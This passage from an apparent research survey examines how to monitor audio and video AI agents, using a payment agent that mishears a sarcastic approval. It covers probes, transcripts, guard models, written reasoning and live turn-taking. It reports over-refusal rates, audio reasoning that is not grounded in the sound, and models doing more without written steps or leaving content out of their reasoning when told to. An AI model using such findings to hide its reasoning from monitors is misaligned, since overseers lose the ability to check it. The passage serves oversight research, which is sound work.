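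A second experiment reduces this concern. The researchers trained a small classifier on a middle layer to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold activated small networks added to later layers to encourage refusal. They trained this system on two collections of disguised requests and tested it on a third. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9 to 2.6 percent, or to 0.4 percent when training also included examples from the third collection. Results varied by model, and Voxtral still gave unsafe answers to 10 and 13 percent of requests on two of the unfamiliar collections.

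Liao and colleagues trained their probes and classifier on audio, so *AEGIS* does not test transfer from text. It does support the premise that a model can retain information about a harmful spoken request even when it complies.

It also measures how often the system makes models refuse harmless requests. On harmless spoken requests that sound dangerous, the system raised the refusal rate by 6.3 percentage points on average. The researchers call this marginal, but the rate almost doubled for Gemma 4, from 10.8 to 21.2 percent, and more than tripled for Voxtral, from 3.2 to 10.9 percent. Ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false refusals. The classifier did limit false refusals, since strengthening refusal on every input raised them by 21.9 points in Qwen2-Audio, compared with 5.3 points when the classifier selected the inputs.

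The same comparison included *SARSteer*, whose refusal direction comes from text. It reduced unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio on all three collections but raised false refusals by 41.6 percentage points, to 78.4 percent. A direction can therefore make a model refuse more often without distinguishing harmful from harmless speech, so a drop in unsafe answers is weak evidence that a text-trained detector would work on sound.

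False alarms are already a problem within text. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On related text models, with the threshold unchanged, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent. Audio-language models themselves also tend to refuse such requests, and *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that adding a written description of the background reduced these refusals. A developer who moves a text detector to speech should expect to reset its threshold on ordinary recordings.

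### Words, objects, tone and timing

Detectors trained on text are most likely to work on spoken words. A transcript preserves the words, speech recognition makes up most of the training of many audio encoders, and the refusal direction that Foo and Lee computed from text had nearly its full effect on spoken requests. Text-trained detectors should also work fairly well on visible objects, because models learn to describe objects in words and MARS worked on images in all five models.

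A harmful request is harder to detect when neither the words nor the picture reveals the harm on its own. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that 98.3 percent of responses were safe when the text stated the danger, but only 53.3 percent were safe when the danger appeared in the image. Qwen3-VL overlooked the dangerous object in 37 percent of 200 failures. In the rest, it responded to the object but missed why the object made the request unsafe.

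A further test paired the same harmful image with either an openly harmful question or an innocent-sounding one. The innocent wording moved the hidden states clearly away from refusal. A detector based on the refusal direction would therefore give the innocent-sounding version a lower score, even though the underlying request was the same. Adding directions computed from harmful text increased refusal of these inputs, but it usually increased refusal of harmless ones too.

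A more basic problem is that a text detector can miss tone. A detector for approval would probably respond to the sarcastic off-camera "yes, go ahead" just as it responds to the written words. It would have transferred well to speech but would still mislead the operator. Models can use sound that a text version omits. Hsu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken questions where intonation, pauses or background noise can matter. It scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone, though part of the difference came from how it formatted its answers.

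Detectors trained on text may partly work for timing in speech and video. Kang and colleagues found that one video model represented the words "before" and "after" somewhat like early and late frames, so a text detector might recognise the rough order of events. But pauses, interruptions and people talking over each other are usually barely recorded in writing.

Off-screen sounds are an intermediate case. Text has words for them, and Selvakumar and colleagues decoded names of sounds from audio tokens, mainly in the last few layers. A text-trained detector for "siren" might therefore work on those tokens. But at the last position before the answer, visual information may already have displaced information about the sound, so the detector could miss a siren that the model had represented earlier.

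An operator could test whether text can supply labels for tone as well. They would write many short conversations in two versions, one with a note such as "(sarcastically)" beside a remark and one without, and compute the average difference between the versions' hidden states at the last position. They would then play the model sincere and sarcastic recordings of the same words, ask about the speaker's tone, and check whether the direction of that difference separates the recordings. If it did, the operator would need far fewer sarcastic recordings to build a monitor. If only a probe trained on sound could separate them, the model would represent spoken sarcasm differently from sarcasm described in text.

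## Monitoring transcripts, captions and written reasoning instead

An operator could transcribe the speech, caption the video, and give the resulting text to a monitor built for text, without using hidden states. This would work with models that developers offer only through an API, and the operator would not need to rebuild the monitor for each new release. A person could also read the text. Detectors trained on text would still receive text, so they would not need to transfer to speech.

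Monitoring transcripts, captions or written reasoning works only if the text is accurate, preserves whatever matters to the decision, and arrives before the agent acts. The agent must also have relied on the content in that text.

That last premise looks like the weakest, but it holds well for some models. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared speech models with cascades, in which Whisper transcribes the recording and a text model answers from the transcript. Three of the cascades used the same language model as the speech model under test, so differences in their answers should come from how each system handles sound. If $A$ is the recording, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct answer, the recording's extra information is

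$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y)-I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When $\Delta I_Y$ is close to zero, Billa's hypothesis predicts that both systems will give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

with $p_o$ the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance.

Ultravox and its cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93 when sorting spoken news items by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, and in 81 percent of these shared errors the transcription was correct. A transcript monitor has nearly the same information as a model like this when the words alone settle the question. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks of this type, so an operator would have to check each model, which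 requires only the models' answers.

However, a monitor that resembles the agent this closely may approve the agent's mistakes. In one of Billa's examples, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada, and both systems answered New York instead of Toronto.

### Errors in the transcript

Speech recognisers can produce fluent text that nobody said. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors in Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. Whisper sometimes turns noise into coherent sentences, and when a speaker says "hey" ten times, it may write the word hundreds of times. Both models also replace unexpected words with more likely ones, for example writing "white rice" when the speaker said "white lice".

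The substitutions are the most dangerous of these errors for the payment agent, because they make the transcript more plausible. If the rest of the call points to a sale, a mumbled "I can't approve that" might be transcribed as "I can approve that". The researchers synthesised 700 sentences designed to provoke such errors. Whisper made them in 153 and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Ordinary speech would cause far fewer, but a monitor that reads only the transcript would have no sign of them.

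Part of the cause lies in the encoder. The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from white noise, and in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors, some replacement in the encoder restored the word the speaker had said. They counted an error as corrected if replacing any one component worked, so this is not a ready-made repair. But it suggests that some of Whisper's expectations about what people are likely to say come from the encoder. Qwen2-Audio uses the same encoder as Whisper large-v3, so a Whisper transcript is not a fully independent check on Qwen2-Audio.

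Bad transcripts leave traces in the recogniser's hidden states. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on these states to separate each model's perfect transcripts from its worst ones. On audiobook speech, the best probe was right 93.4 percent of the time for Whisper and 70.2 percent for Qwen2-Audio. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, the figures were 88.1 and 83.6 percent. The test left out transcripts between perfect and worst, such as one with "can" in place of "can't". The labels were also based on the share of wrong words, so they don't distinguish invented text from misheard text.

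Another probe separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28 of Whisper's decoder, even though Whisper had transcribed the non-speech clips as coherent words. The speech and the noise came from different collections, which probably made the task easier. Still, an operator could use such a probe to discard invented sentences, or suppress them as AudioSAE did by steering Whisper's features. Repetition has an unusually local cause. Switching off one of the 640 attention heads through which Whisper's decoder receives information from the audio suppressed 78 percent of repetitions in a set of 102 recordings. A simple text filter could also catch a word repeated hundreds of times.

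These probes are white-box tools, but they need access only to the internals of the recogniser, which the operator can download and keep unchanged. The agent itself can stay closed. Reading a network's middle layers can produce false text too. When Glazer and colleagues passed vectors from intermediate layers of Qwen2-Audio's encoder to its language model, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of 400 recordings. They suspect the model had memorised it from a dataset of acted emotions.

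### What the words leave out

A perfect transcript of minute seven still reads "yes, go ahead". Billa's study included 690 clips from television shows that systems had to classify as sarcastic or not, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.0 percent using only Whisper's transcripts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1 percent using the recordings.

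Gemini also has a different language model, so the eight-point difference does not isolate the value of tone. Billa's matched comparisons remove this confound for the open models, but no cascade could use Gemini's own language model. The open speech models gained little or nothing from access to the sound. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 61.0 percent, Ultravox 57.7 and Qwen2-Audio 52.8. Newer models may do better, but giving a monitor the recording does not ensure it will use the tone. The 60 percent also does not mean that a transcript would help much with the payment, because scripted dialogue often contains an absurd or exaggerated phrase that gives the sarcasm away, and "yes, go ahead" has no such phrase.

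Text is more useful for the off-camera voice. Software that separates speakers can label the remark as coming from someone other than the customer, and a timestamped caption can record that the customer's mouth was closed. A text monitor could then infer that the customer had not approved anything. This fails if the software assigns the remark to the wrong speaker, or if the caption describes the more noticeable smiling and nodding but omits the closed mouth. Captions from models that process sound and picture together cannot safely replace a transcript, because these models often leave out sounds that do not match the picture.

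A captioner has to choose what to write down before anyone knows which details will matter. An operator who knows in advance that approvals matter can reduce this problem by asking, for each apparent approval, who spoke, whether they were on screen, and how they sounded. The monitor then uses the transcript to find passages worth checking and goes back to the recording to judge them.

### Guard models that take the recording directly

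A guard model is a separate model that reads a request, and sometimes the reply, and judges whether it breaks a safety policy. Guard models that accept sound and video can use the tone that transcription loses. *OmniGuard* (December 2025) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni on about 210,000 examples. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 181,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning to cases where the model gave inconsistent verdicts. Both systems explain their verdicts. The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter versions on harmful inputs. The two systems were tested on different benchmarks, so the columns are not directly comparable.

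| Input | *OmniGuard* | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Video | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| Audio, average | 65.8 | 86.0 |
| MuTox, toxic speech | 43.7 | 45.4 |

GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 86.4 over 24 benchmarks of harmful requests, but only 72.9 over eight benchmarks of harmful replies, none of which included video. Its audio average is misleadingly high because two of the five audio benchmarks barely distinguish a guard from a general model. The ordinary Qwen3-Omni also scored above 99 on both.

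MuTox, which contains recorded human speech, is the hardest test for both. *OmniGuard* scored 87.8 when a synthesiser read out harmful prompts, twice its score on MuTox. Its 75.4 percent accuracy on MuTox, together with its F1 score, implies that in every hundred clips the guard correctly flagged about ten and misclassified about 25. A version trained without any audio did about as well on the audio tests as versions trained with it (65.1 against 64.6). This suggests that much of the guard's skill with sound is recognising harmful words.

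Neither guard was built to detect a false approval, because "yes, go ahead" doesn't violate any safety policy. An operator could instruct a general omni-modal model to check for one, but its output would be a separate assessment of the call and would not show what the agent had heard.

The written explanation, however fluent, is weak evidence even of how the guard itself reached its verdict. In both projects, another model wrote the training explanations after receiving the correct verdict, so the guard learned from justifications of known answers. Training on these explanations may still improve the guard's judgments. *OmniGuard*'s audio score rose from 63.7 to 65.8 when they were included.

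### Written reasoning about sound

Many agents write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text comes from the monitored model itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that such reasoning gives overseers a chance to notice an intention to misbehave, but that this chance may be fragile. For the recorded call, the operator would hope to find a line such as "the customer sounds pleased and agrees".

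A line of written reasoning about a recording is useful only if it came from the recording. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this with Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. They altered the recordings and had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the new reasoning matched the original. When they replaced the recordings with silence, Audio Flamingo 3 still wrote much the same reasoning, with an average rating of 3.65 on MMAU, a broad audio benchmark.

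The researchers describe Qwen2.5-Omni as better grounded because it often wrote that it could hear no signal, and its similarity score fell to 2.35 on animal sounds. But it scored 3.39 on MMAU, not far below the other model. Some of this similarity must come from the question and answer options, which stayed the same. Scoring two unrelated accounts of the same question would show how much.

Speech also easily misled the models. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75 to about 25 percent when a synthetic voice, no louder than the original sound, repeated a wrong answer in the recording. Someone repeating "approved" in the background of a call might affect an agent similarly.

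Mousavi and colleagues then kept the recordings unchanged and edited the reasoning. Cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler text changed many answers, while paraphrasing it changed almost none. The answers therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, although the reasoning did not reliably depend on the sound. A monitor can use this text as evidence of what the agent is about to do, but it is much weaker evidence of what was in the call.

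Later work confirms that a correct answer does not mean the reasoning is sound. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored nine audio models on several related qualities, including whether the sounds they named were present and whether each step followed from the one before. One model identified a speaker's accent correctly, but it described the sound only by naming the accent, and its reasoning repeated that name. Qwen2.5-Omni described the speech in detail and reasoned coherently, but gave the wrong answer because it lacked knowledge of Indian English.

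Only one of the six scores compares the text with the recording, using a model that matches sounds with captions. It might detect a mention of a dog that isn't in the recording, but probably not an invented tone of voice. The study also used scores to classify reasoning as having "no causal effect" on the answer, and did not edit the reasoning to test for such an effect. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, has a similar limit. It classifies stated reasoning as grounded, partial, ungrounded or contradictory by comparing it with a reference transcript and metadata, so it can check a claim about sarcasm only if the metadata mentions sarcasm.

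Training can also make reasoning look more grounded than it is. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a verifying model checks training examples against a written description instead of the audio itself. One requirement is that the reasoning "must sound as if it comes solely from listening to the audio". A model trained on these examples may well listen better, but phrases such as "I can hear" will reflect the style of the examples as much as what the model heard.

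Sometimes there is no written reasoning to monitor. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) observed that existing audio models performed best with little or no reasoning and got worse as it grew longer, which gave their developers a practical reason to switch it off.

General-purpose models are moving in the same direction for a different reason: they need less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives one of the measurements in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems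 that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. It found that better pretraining lets models do more without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write.

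The 40-minute figure is for mathematics, and difficulty there may not translate to hearing. But a person recognises a sarcastic "yes" in a second or two. If a model can solve a six-minute problem without written steps, it is unlikely to need them to interpret a short remark, so the remark could affect the model's decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

### Speech that has not finished

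For a recorded call, the operator can hold the payment until every check is complete. A live call leaves less time. If the customer says "yes, go ahead", pauses, and adds "is what I'd say if the price were lower", a monitor that judges only the first three words will approve a payment the customer was declining.

Conventional voice assistants wait for the speaker to stop before they respond, but a full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi, one such model, takes in the user's speech and its own as parallel streams and produces its next piece of speech and text at every time step. When it is silent, it outputs a padding token. Nothing marks the end of a turn, so the model can interrupt or murmur agreement while the other person talks. A monitor therefore has no natural moment to make its decision.

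Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, tested whether Moshi's hidden states reveal what will happen next in a conversation. They connected two copies of Moshi, each receiving the other's audio tokens as input, and had them play an agent and a customer arranging a medical appointment. This produced 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each. In some, the researchers randomly replaced tokens to imitate a poor connection.

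They trained small recurrent networks on the states of Moshi's last layer to do two tasks. The first was to predict, at every time step, whether a stretch of speech was about to end, counting a silence of at least 80 milliseconds as an end. The second was to predict at each ending whether the same speaker would continue or the other would take over. To measure how early the information appeared, they withheld up to 1.92 seconds of the most recent states. They ran both tasks with the states of the speaking copy and those of the listening copy.

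Both kinds of state could be used to make predictions ahead of time, and these were more accurate on a clean line than on a noisy one. Accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead, but it fell more slowly for who would speak next than for when a stretch would end. Predicting who will speak next is more useful for the payment agent, because a monitor could use the prediction as a cue to wait after "yes, go ahead".

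Riera and colleagues regard the scores as optimistic because they never fell to chance, even at the longest delays. All the conversations started from the same scenario, so the networks may have learned its usual rhythm. Each network was trained on 32 conversations and tested on eight. The listening copy was also predicting the behavior of a nearly identical model, and people pause less predictably. The study did not compare these predictions with ones made from the audio alone, so it does not show that a turn-taking monitor needs hidden states.

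Other monitors also have delays. Glazer and colleagues' transcript-quality probe reads the token that ends the transcript, which is too late to judge a sentence in progress. GuardReasoner-Omni generates about 177 tokens per judgment, even after training that rewarded brevity. At 50 tokens per second, each judgment would take about three and a half seconds, which is acceptable before a payment but not before every spoken reply. A linear probe, by contrast, can score each slice of sound as the model processes it.

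A model can also write out reasoning while someone is still speaking. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to decide repeatedly during speech whether to wait, write a visible update or answer. A monitor could read these updates before the agent acts, though they may be as weakly grounded in the audio as other written reasoning.

The operator can avoid much of the time pressure by delaying actions but not speech. The agent can keep talking while the software holds the payment for a few seconds after the customer's turn ends. Full-duplex speech is then a serious problem mainly when the spoken reply itself causes harm, because nobody can take it back.

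### Which approach answers which question

The table compares these approaches on the monitor's four questions about the remark. It also covers editing the recording and running the agent again, another method that needs no hidden states.

| Approach | Did it reach the model? | Did the model read it correctly? | Did it affect the answer? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and captions | No | No | No | Yes for recordings, harder live |
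| Guard model | No | No | No | Yes, if the action can wait |
| Written reasoning | Unreliably | Partly, if the agent mentions it | Partly | Usually |
| Edited recording | Yes, if the answer changes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Probe on the agent | Yes | Yes, if well tested | No | Yes |
| Patching | Yes, if the answer changes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |

The case against white-box tools is stronger than the first two rows suggest. Transcripts and guard models cannot show what happened inside the agent, but an independent system that detects the sarcasm may be enough for an operator who only wants to prevent a wrong payment. Operators can also test what influences the agent without access to hidden states, by editing a recording and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

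Hidden states are most useful when an edit changes nothing, because a probe can help show whether the agent lost the tone, misread it or did not use it. A probe also needs little enough compute to run on every call, whereas a guard model has to process the whole recording again.

A sensible arrangement for the payment agent would use the transcript to find every apparent approval, and speaker labels to rule out people who cannot authorise a payment. A probe on the agent's hidden states would then check the tone of those passages. If the probe flagged a passage, or the recogniser's hidden states suggested a bad transcript, a guard model or a person would listen to those few seconds. This resembles the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for text, except that the last stage needs the audio. If the agent were available only through an API, the operator could run the probe on a separate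 open model instead. That might still catch the sarcasm, but it would no longer provide evidence of what the agent had heard.
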